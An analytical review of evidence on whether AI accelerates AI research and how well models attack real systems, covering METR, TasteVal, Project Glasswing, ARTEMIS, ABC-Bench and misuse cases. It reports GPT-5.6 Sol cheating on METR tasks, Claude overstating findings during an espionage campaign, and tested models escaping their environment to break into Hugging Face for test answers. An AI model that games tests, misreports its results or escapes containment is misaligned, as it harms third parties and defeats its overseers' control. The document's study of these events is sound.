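An agent that can carry out an attack by writing code and running commands can also do much of a software engineer's ordinary work, including work on the next AI model. Companies treat this as a dangerous capability because AI that sharply sped up AI development could produce much more capable models before anyone had time to test them or improve the safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all track this capability in their safety frameworks, as Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) note in *TasteVal*, and companies set thresholds for it.

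People who argue that AI has reached this point, or is close to it, cite four kinds of finding:

- AI finishes coding tasks in a test.
- Software teams accept the code it writes.
- Developers who use it release more software.
- AI research advances faster.

An AI that finishes coding tasks does not necessarily speed up software development or AI research. Code can pass every automatic check and still be too messy to keep, and many accepted changes may not produce a product that anyone wants. Faster programming does little to speed up research if researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments to run or deciding which ones to try.

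### METR's task-length measure

The best-known measure of finishing tasks is METR's "50% time horizon", which Kwa, Bloom and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR times people with relevant experience on a set of software and research tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve to the model's success rate. The horizon is the human working time at which that curve crosses 50%. If t is the time a task takes a person and h is the model's horizon, the curve has the form

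chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where k describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a horizon of 12 hours and k is 1. It would succeed at half of 12-hour tasks, 80% of three-hour tasks and 90% of tasks that take 80 minutes. To be 99% reliable, it would have to stick to tasks of about seven minutes. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that someone can hand the model 12 hours of work and expect to get it back finished. Nor does it mean that the model works for 12 hours, since it may be much faster than a person.

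*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports a time horizon of about two hours for OpenAI's o3 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The two models were released about ten months apart, so the horizon doubled roughly every four months in that period, faster than the seven-month doubling in the title.

METR has since had trouble measuring the best models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer, so a few successes or failures can change the result a lot. In June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as success. METR does not consider any of these numbers robust. Choices in the analysis also affect recent models' results more. When METR corrected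 a modelling mistake in March 2026, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measure for METR with much longer and more open-ended tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models do worse on work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. This weakness matters for AI research in particular, because nobody can check automatically whether a research direction is worth pursuing.

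### From passing tests to saving time

Even in programming, work that passes an automatic check may not satisfy a colleague. SWE-bench tests AI on real problems from open-source projects. Maintainers of those projects rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed, usually because of poor code quality or ignored conventions. A developer who has to rewrite a passing change may save little time.

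METR's 2025 trial measured how long sixteen experienced developers took to complete 246 tasks, which they brought from large open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. They took 19% longer with it, but afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

Because the tasks that allowed AI were chosen at random, the trial is good evidence that the AI tools of early 2025 caused the slowdown for these developers. It provides little evidence about newcomers or small new projects, where an assistant can help more, and none about current agents. Its most lasting result is the gap between the effect developers believed AI had and its measured effect. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's case that its models posed little risk from automated AI research, which relied partly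 on a staff survey. METR cited its earlier research on such surveys and concluded that the answers provided little evidence either way.

METR started a successor trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but many developers refused to take part or held back certain tasks because they did not want to work without AI. METR explained in February 2026 that this probably makes AI look less useful than it is. For example, if AI halved the time for half of all tasks and made no difference to the rest, it would save 25% of the total time, assuming all tasks take equally long without AI. If developers held back four in five of the tasks where AI helps, the trial would show a saving of only about 8%.

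The developers who returned from the first trial finished about 18% faster with AI, and the new recruits about 4% faster, but neither result was clearly different from zero. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) corrects later reports of an 18% productivity boost. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), estimates a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help substantially. The missing tasks affect all these figures. The refusals are a sign that developers now value AI highly, though the first trial showed that developers can value a tool that slows them down.

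### A company that doubled its accepted changes

If developers won't work without AI, researchers have to study workplaces where people choose when to start using it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told staff to use AI to double the number of accepted pull requests (proposed changes to a program) per engineer. The company reached the target ten months later.

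| | Early 2025 | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with written comments from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, even though a target like this gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain in output.

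He and colleagues estimated how much of the increase came from AI by comparing each developer's output before and after they started using it, relative to colleagues in the same month whose use had not changed. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started and continued to rise with use, reaching about 1.5 times its earlier level. The rest of the doubling occurred among all developers at the same time. AI could still have caused it, for instance through better models or automated reviewers, but so could any other company-wide change. He and colleagues therefore estimate that AI multiplied the company's output by between 1.5 and 2.09.

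The true gain could be below the lower figure. Developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, and the most productive ones may have used it more. Two other statistical methods gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant, though He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but about 12% in older ones, which was not statistically significant. That fits METR's finding of a slowdown on mature projects. Most companies would probably gain less than this one, which was keen on AI and put no limit on spending.

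The meaning of "accepted" also changed during the study. Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests as before, and reviewers increasingly approved them without comment. The company did not undo a larger share of changes than before, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but problems that make code hard to maintain can take years to appear.

### More code, fewer extra releases

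Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match.

One would expect a gap of this size if writing code is only part of making software. Suppose it takes 35% of the time needed for a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast while design, testing and review take as long as before. The whole release then takes 0.65 + 0.35/2.8 = 0.775 of the original time, so a team can make about 29% more releases. Even if writing code took no time, the team could make only 54% more. The gap may have a different explanation, such as developers putting more into each release or writing more code that nobody uses. But if testing and review hold up releases, better programming agents alone will not speed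 them up much.

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. METR researcher Kwa (2026) used several economic models to conclude that coding agents had still more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. The models assume that a line of code is as valuable as it was before 2025. This assumption is the weakest part of the argument, since people who can get code with little effort will ask for code they would never have bothered to write. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

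### Choosing experiments

Research also depends on deciding which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. TasteVal measures this skill separately from programming. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight AI research problems on topics such as selecting training data and making models resist adversarial prompts. The model being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while another agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing time on one high-end chip.

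Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, without AI help in choosing experiments. The best human attempt on each problem was the baseline. If the best expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' attempts.

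The pace of improvement depends on how it is measured. Efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. But models' final scores, regardless of how much computing they used, have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of acceleration. Recent models seem to reach good answers much sooner, without the answers improving nearly as fast.

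TasteVal's problems are easier than frontier research in one important way, because each comes with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by half or more. The drop could be due to chance, since there were only four problems. The experts had not tried the harder version, so it is unclear how they would compare with the models on it.

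None of the 540 solutions that models submitted contained a component that was new to the literature. The experts' solutions didn't either, so this result doesn't show that models cannot invent. The problems may simply have rewarded careful combinations of known methods. In the transcripts Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the best experts handled chance variation better than the model Claude Fable 5.1. They measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, whereas the model rarely repeated an experiment to check.

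"AI makes research 2.3 times as fast" would be a merged claim, because TasteVal's results are single-task results. TasteVal gives models a prepared problem and measures how well they use one resource, and no team of researchers did its work faster. The distinction matters for forecasts. In one forecasting model, better research judgement alone makes AI progress keep accelerating in 51% of simulations, and putting in TasteVal's trend raises that share to 88%. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes, among other things, that models get better at choosing which problems to work on as fast as they get better at choosing experiments.

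### Whether AI companies are speeding up

A company could look for a speed-up by tracking the progress of its own models. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and investment.

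A steady index is evidence against a large effect, but it can't rule one out. If each advance is harder to find than the last, progress would have slowed without AI, and AI may have kept it steady. The company also chooses what goes into the index.

In November 2026, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, had called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps build its successors) a major factor in the company's recent gains. This could be consistent with the October statement if AI has started to matter more since then, or if it does a large share of the work without raising the pace. But his interview remark included no figures or comparison, so it can't show what caused the gains, and the October data deserve more weight.

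METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on the company's internal evidence. It estimates that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR had much better access than most outsiders, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers cannot check how METR separated AI's contribution from other causes.

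The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's pace of progress also roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. Agents at the time were too weak to have caused that. Anthropic may have gone through the same change a year later. Epoch AI likewise found that the earlier acceleration coincided with reasoning models, and that it did not appear on a test that gives models few attempts and no tools. The pace of progress can clearly double without AI's help, though AI may still have contributed at Anthropic.

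### Faster-falling pretraining loss

OpenAI has published evidence from an earlier stage of development. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next piece of text, or token, in a huge collection of documents. Its loss measures how badly the model predicts text that it has not seen:

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), gave figures on this measure for the company's models since GPT-3.5, using a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Pachocki argued that AI companies should base shared safety limits partly on this measure.

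Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data for METR. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model assigned to the right token grew by about 2% a year before that date and by about 17% a year after it.

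This doesn't mean that OpenAI's research or its models' abilities are advancing seven times as fast. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2's loss was close to that of GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. GPT-5.2 was nevertheless far more capable, and almost all of that improvement came from later stages of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's loss curve and likewise notes that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code.

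The recent break also doesn't appear in two broader indexes of capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR suggested in December, only as a hypothesis, that models may differ in how well they use additional output. The break could also be a measurement error, because OpenAI's sample of code is small and its newer models divide text into tokens differently.

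If the break is real, something made pretraining improve faster, and research done by AI is only one possible cause. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research to larger training runs all at once. The timing fits, since OpenAI's president described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. If this explanation is right, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog. If the loss kept falling quickly over several more models, that would be harder to explain without AI, unless OpenAI was also using far more computing power. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing how much computing power each model used. A lower loss from the same computing power would mean that its methods had improved, though only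 its research records could show whether people or AI had found the improvements.

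## Authorised tests on live systems and in laboratories

Most of the studies so far used tasks built for testing. Some owners of software, networks and laboratories have also let AI work on systems that exist for other reasons. Nobody plants flaws in these systems or knows beforehand how many there are, so a success doesn't depend on a route the testers arranged. But an owner who agrees to a test usually provides access, stops defenders from interfering and checks the results, which is help that an attacker doesn't get.

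### Project Glasswing

The largest such effort is Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations use Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company started the project in April 2026 with about 50 partners and committed up to $100 million in free usage.

Epoch AI counted publicly recorded flaws of high or critical severity at 21 organisations that used the model. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. It will probably keep growing, because flaws take time to reach the public record.

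The better model can't explain the whole increase, because spending on the search rose too. If the organisations spent 3.6 times as much as in 2025 and found as many flaws per dollar, they would have reached the May figure without a better model. They would probably have needed to spend even more, since the easiest flaws are usually found first, but $100 million in credits makes a large increase in spending plausible. OpenAI was funding a similar programme, Daybreak. To separate the two causes, someone would have to run an older and a newer model on the same code with the same budget.

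Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The earlier search had presumably removed some of the easier flaws, which makes the increase more impressive. But Anthropic, which reported the comparison in May, didn't give the budget or staff time for either search.

Other partners also reported strong results. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, estimated that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. These companies know their own code well enough to judge the results, but partners that found little have less reason to publish.

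### From candidate flaws to fixes

Anthropic also scans open-source software, where outsiders can check more of the results. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for all its models up to 2 November:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models found | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Flaws that the firms judged to be real | 6,009 |
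| Flaws that Anthropic reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Flaws that maintainers fixed | 629 |

The firms judged 94% of the candidates they reviewed to be real, but they had reviewed only one in six, and Anthropic gives them the most serious ones first. The 94% also includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 reports, most of its total, straight to maintainers without this review.

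The models also seem to exaggerate how serious the flaws are. About five months into the project, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity, whose employer sells information about software flaws, also noticed that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 fixes while its detailed ledger showed 202.

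In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier responded to the May figures by objecting that almost nothing had been fixed and that Anthropic was withholding the details. Security researchers normally withhold details until a fix exists, because publishing them would help attackers. Schneier is right about the shortage of fixes, but it isn't evidence that the model is weak, because an unfixed flaw is more useful to an attacker than a fixed one.

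Finding a flaw is also only part of an attack, so Glasswing's totals don't count real-world completions of one.

### The curl result

In May 2026 the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program installed on billions of devices, received a Mythos Preview report that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), writes in *curl up 2026 summary* that the team checked them and found one low-severity flaw, three false positives and one ordinary bug. (Epoch AI counts the ordinary bug as a fourth false positive.) Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing".

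curl is an unusually hard place to find anything new. Its developers had tested it intensively for years, and other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months. Stenberg never got access to the model, so somebody else ran the scan.

But many flaws remained. The next release fixed 18, including one that had been in the code for 25 years, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. Stenberg then announced 22 more for the October release, one of high severity. The May result therefore shows only that one scan found little. Earlier tools may have already found the flaws that Mythos Preview could find, or the scan may not have been thorough.

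curl's maintainers later joined a scanning service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects. It reported 45 vulnerabilities in November, according to Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. The maintainers confirmed only five, all of low severity, but accepted another 36 as ordinary bugs. The scanner was therefore right at least 41 times out of 45 that something was wrong with the code, and wrong most of the time that it was a security problem. This may partly explain how reviewers can approve 94% of Anthropic's findings while some maintainers see little of value in them.

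Stenberg's account also suggests that some of the rise at Epoch AI's 21 organisations would probably have happened without Mythos Preview. By late May, curl was receiving security reports at twice the 2025 rate. Stenberg says that good reports began arriving in large numbers around March, before Project Glasswing began, and that researchers now use AI extensively.

### UK government code and AISI's cloud platform

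The UK government has also tried frontier models on its own systems. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how teams from nine government organisations met weekly for a month in 2026 to search the government's public code with them. The teams made 407 findings, some of them critical, and spent £13,000 on the models, or about £32 per finding.

That figure excludes the staff, who did much of the work. In one team, six AI agents checked each other's conclusions in turn, and then a person checked every line. Another team started with the output of ordinary scanning tools, so some of its findings may not be attributable to AI. Departments already knew about some of the weaknesses and had protected against them. The centre found that the design of the process mattered more than the choice of model, which is another reason not to attribute Glasswing's results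 to Mythos Preview alone.

Finding a flaw in code is easier than using it against a running system. In *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, AISI tested models on the harder task using a staging copy of its own research platform, which engineers use to try out changes. The copy had the same defences as the version AISI's researchers use but held no real data. The models started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach information that a researcher shouldn't be able to see.

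On a staging copy, one model combined five separate steps to get into other users' work, using less than £150 of computing. AISI's engineers hadn't known about the weakness and thought a routine review would probably have missed it. This is close to a real-world completion because nobody had planted the route, but the staging copy had no real users.

AISI also asked a model to review the platform's source code. This produced the most warnings of serious flaws, but many of the reported flaws were minor, impossible to exploit or deliberate design choices. Although this method took the least effort to set up, it took the most staff time overall because only the most experienced engineers could sort the results.

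The exercise gives some evidence on detection, which the cyber ranges mostly lacked. A basic commercial alert system flagged nothing the autonomous agent did. A more advanced system detected some of the agent's more aggressive behaviour, such as repeated attempts to use login credentials. AISI doesn't describe anyone trying to shut the agent out, so the exercise can't show whether these warnings would have come early enough to do so.

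### ARTEMIS and the professionals

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford-led study, compared how AI agents and ten professionals performed at finding flaws in a university's live computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. Each professional was paid $2,000 and had a student-level account and up to ten hours to work. Lin and colleagues counted only the first ten hours of the agents' longest runs.

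One of the agents was ARTEMIS, which Lin and colleagues built. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model sends other models to investigate several leads at once, and a separate step checks each finding before submission. Each flaw earned points for how hard it was to find (D), how hard it was to exploit (E) and how much it mattered to the university (W, from 1 to 8):

score if exploited = D + E + W

score if only confirmed = D − 0.2E + W

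Suppose a critical flaw has D = 5, E = 5 and W = 8. It earns 18 points if the participant exploits it and 12 if they only confirm that it exists.

| | Flaws reported | Share valid | Total score | Rank out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 | 1 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 | 2 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 | 7 |
| OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 | 11 |
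| CyAgent, a simpler agent, with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 | 15 |

ARTEMIS's second place doesn't depend much on the scoring rule. The same version also comes second on severity alone and third on the number of valid flaws. However, Lin and colleagues ran each version only once and say their samples are too small for statistical tests.

Lin and colleagues report that some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional, but the $18 version came seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about as much as a professional.

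GPT-5's results show how poorly a single-task score can predict performance on a live network. On the Cybench puzzles, GPT-5 scored 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the university network, it beat half the professionals when run in ARTEMIS but came last when run in CyAgent. The software around the model hardly matters on short puzzles but matters a lot when there are thousands of machines to keep track of.

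ARTEMIS struggled with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to control Windows machines through a web page, and ARTEMIS missed it. But both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that people had given up on because their browsers wouldn't open its page. When Lin and colleagues gave the GPT-5 version hints about four of the flaws it had missed, it found all four, so it seems to have had more trouble noticing weaknesses than exploiting them.

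This test comes closer to a real attack than a cyber range does, but the university's IT staff knew about it and approved suspicious actions they would otherwise have blocked. The network also wasn't an especially hard target, since every professional found at least one critical flaw. However, the models are more than a year old, so the comparison probably understates what current agents could do.

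### ABC-Bench and a laboratory robot

In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents three biology tasks at a computer and then tested one of the tasks in a laboratory. The agents had to design pieces of DNA that would join into a longer sequence, disguise a sequence from the safety checks that DNA suppliers run, and program a robot to join pieces of DNA. Between 9 and 13 experts attempted each task without AI, with up to five hours per task.

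Liu and colleagues report that every agent beat the median expert on all three tasks. The experts averaged 33%, 22% and 20%, while the lowest-scoring agents got 70%, 39% and 51%. On the task about safety checks, though, four of the eight models refused all or nearly all attempts, so the result for that task comes from the other four.

The experts were also at a disadvantage because they had to write programs for work that a biologist would normally do by hand or with a dedicated design tool. Some lost marks through coding mistakes, so the gap partly reflects skill in programming rather than in biology.

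For the laboratory test, OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote programs for a robot that moves small amounts of liquid. Liu and colleagues sequenced the DNA and confirmed that all three attempts had joined it correctly. Three successes don't establish reliability, since a method that works half the time would succeed in all three attempts one time in eight.

The model did better in the laboratory than in the simulated version of the task. The laboratory test was easier because a human assistant helped. When a program failed to load, the assistant copied the error message back to the model and asked for a correction. In the simulation, the model had to check its own work and didn't always do so.

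The assistant also gave the model the instructions for a commercial kit, photographs of the robot and a list of what each container held. The kit supplied the right materials, whereas novices in the Active Site trial had to choose their own and often chose wrongly. The robot did the precise handling, so neither the person nor the model needed that skill. The test shows that a model can direct a machine through one well-known procedure in a stocked laboratory, but not that a novice could set up such a laboratory or carry out a longer project.

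### OpenAI's laboratory study

A model can also improve a laboratory method without doing the physical work. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a project with the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio. GPT-5 suggested changes to a standard method for copying DNA in bacteria, scientists tried them, and GPT-5 used the results to suggest more. The final method produced 79 times as many correct copies as the standard method from the same amount of DNA.

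OpenAI's summary attributes this gain to a "novel mechanism" that GPT-5 introduced. That mechanism, which changed how the pieces of DNA join, raised the yield only 2.6-fold on its own, while a much simpler change in how the scientists prepared the bacteria raised it 36-fold.

When the scientists retested the eight best of the 44 versions of the joining step, many had smaller effects than at first. This is to be expected, because each version had been measured only once and some will have done well by luck. The scientists repeated the final experiments three times, so the 79-fold figure is more reliable. But no scientists tried to improve the method without GPT-5, so the study doesn't measure uplift.

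The Axios headline *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) overstates what the model did, although the article explains that people carried out the experiments. In a separate test, a robot ran the standard method and an early GPT-5 version of it. GPT-5's version improved on the standard method by about as much as when people did the work, but the robot produced roughly a tenth as many bacterial colonies as people did.

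How much a higher yield helps also depends on whether yield is what limits the work. OpenAI notes that efficient copying is important for large collections of DNA variants. Someone who needs one correct copy and can already make it gains little from having 79.

### What permission changes

The access that owners grant matters most when an attacker would need effort to get it. Anyone can read open-source code, so a criminal with the same model could run much the same search as Anthropic. But ARTEMIS and the AISI agent started with valid accounts, which an attacker would have to obtain first. Getting one may not be very hard at a university with thousands of students, but it could be at an organisation with few users and strict login checks.

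Authorised testers also have little need to hide, as in a range without defenders. How much this inflates the results depends on the network, since AISI's basic alert system wouldn't have raised the alarm anyway.

Defenders have to sort the real flaws in a model's output from the false alarms and then fix all the serious ones, which is why Anthropic and the UK government both found that human review slowed them down. An attacker needs only one working flaw and can often check it by trying to exploit it. A high rate of false alarms therefore protects defenders less than it appears to, unless failed attempts alert them.

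Authorised biology studies in the laboratory use harmless materials and provide working equipment and people who know how to use it. These studies therefore can't show whether AI would help someone obtain regulated materials, work safely with a dangerous organism or avoid attention while doing so.

Some conditions make the AI look weaker than it would be if an attacker used it. The university study's rules banned deceiving staff, disrupting services and touching any system outside the agreed list. A criminal could ignore these rules, and might get further by tricking one employee into giving up a password than the agents did in ten hours of searching.

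## Incidents in which AI acted against real targets

People have used AI to attack live systems without the owners' permission, and in 2026 models being tested broke into real systems outside the test. The misuse cases show how attackers use AI in practice, but people directed the attacks, so it is hard to tell how much the AI contributed. In the test incidents, the models chose their real targets themselves, but they were running with some safeguards off.

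### The 2025 espionage campaign

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

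Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Claude mapped networks, found weaknesses, wrote attack code, tested stolen login details and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. People chose the targets and built the software that coordinated the work. They also decided when to start breaking in, whether to use the stolen login details and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack.

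The 80% to 90% figure is Claude's share of the work, not its success rate. It also doesn't show that Claude could have carried out the attacks alone, because people still had to approve moves from one stage to the next and check its results. Claude often overstated its findings, for example by claiming to have login details that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

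The campaign also doesn't show how much uplift AI provided, because nobody knows how many of the 30 organisations the group could have broken into without it. Anthropic nevertheless concludes that less experienced groups "can now potentially perform large-scale attacks of this nature". That may be true, but the campaign is poor evidence for it, because the attackers were a well-resourced state group with its own custom software.

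The security blog mbgsec (2025) complained that Anthropic had published nothing that would let others investigate, such as code, recorded network traffic or indicators of compromise (traces, such as internet addresses, that defenders can look for in their own records). The blog also asked why Chinese attackers would use Claude when they had plenty of Chinese models and would want to keep their methods secret. The lack of data is the more serious objection, because outsiders can't check the number of intrusions, the AI's share of the work or who was responsible. The choice of Claude looks less strange now that Anthropic has described other Chinese-speaking attackers using it, though that evidence also comes from Anthropic.

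*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a spring 2026 assessment by the Washington think tank CSIS, accepts that the campaign was significant but argues that autonomous attacks "remain largely aspirational". CSIS considers a breach of nine Mexican government agencies more representative. In that case, one capable operator used Claude Code and ChatGPT to work much faster but still directed every stage.

### Misuse reported in 2026

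By September 2026 Anthropic had found many more cases. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the hacking cases, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen material.

| Attacker | Organisations targeted | Known results |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage group with a Russian-speaking operator | More than 20 | Email records from at least eight organisations, and over 300,000 national identity records |
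| Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | No total given | Over a terabyte of data from one technology provider, and data on about 200 customers of another |
| Chinese-speaking espionage group | About 50 | Student data, citizens' records from a government agency, and access to a retailer's systems |
| French-speaking hacktivist | No total given | About 140,000 records that included people's political opinions |

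These cases suggest that CSIS's description is out of date, at least for the most advanced attackers. In one attack by a suspected ShinyHunters affiliate, AI agents did nearly all the work of stealing login data for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. But Anthropic chose these cases because they were the most notable it had found, and warns that they are not typical.

The evidence is also easier to check than it was in 2025. Anthropic published indicators of compromise for several of the groups, and Microsoft had separately described the method that the Russian espionage group used against hotel guests.

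The evidence about who can now carry out such attacks is weaker. Under the heading "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", Anthropic argues that AI has closed much of the gap between individuals and state groups. It defines uplift as the extra harm done with AI beyond what would be done without it, but it never observed these attackers working without AI. Some of them also weren't beginners. Two members of the Chinese-speaking group were computing undergraduates, and one of them had interned at a security company. The heading is therefore a merged claim that presents real-world completion as uplift.

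The hacking cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which the attackers used despite the safeguards. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models and points to their stronger safeguards. However, the public can't use the Mythos models, and undetected misuse would not appear in the report.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym to test the hacking ability of several models with reduced safeguards. The models got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. Nobody had told them to attack it. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but an unreleased research model of comparable scale did most of the hacking.

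According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of one. They obtained a limited amount of private data and login details for the company's messaging system. They also took control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets, but the company was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' data.

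Hugging Face noticed the attack first, through monitoring that uses AI to sort security alerts. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity on its own systems, and it connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. Kahn and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* that Hugging Face had contained the attack before OpenAI got in touch.

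OpenAI could have caught the agents much earlier. One of its teams had seen an agent use the internet without permission in late May, but the staff who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand how serious this was. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that the monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

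This is the best public evidence that AI can break into a company with working defences. Hugging Face had monitoring and security staff, and the agents used flaws that nobody had known about. But the agents spread through its systems over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches someone within minutes on any day. A company that already had such alerts might have stopped the agents sooner.

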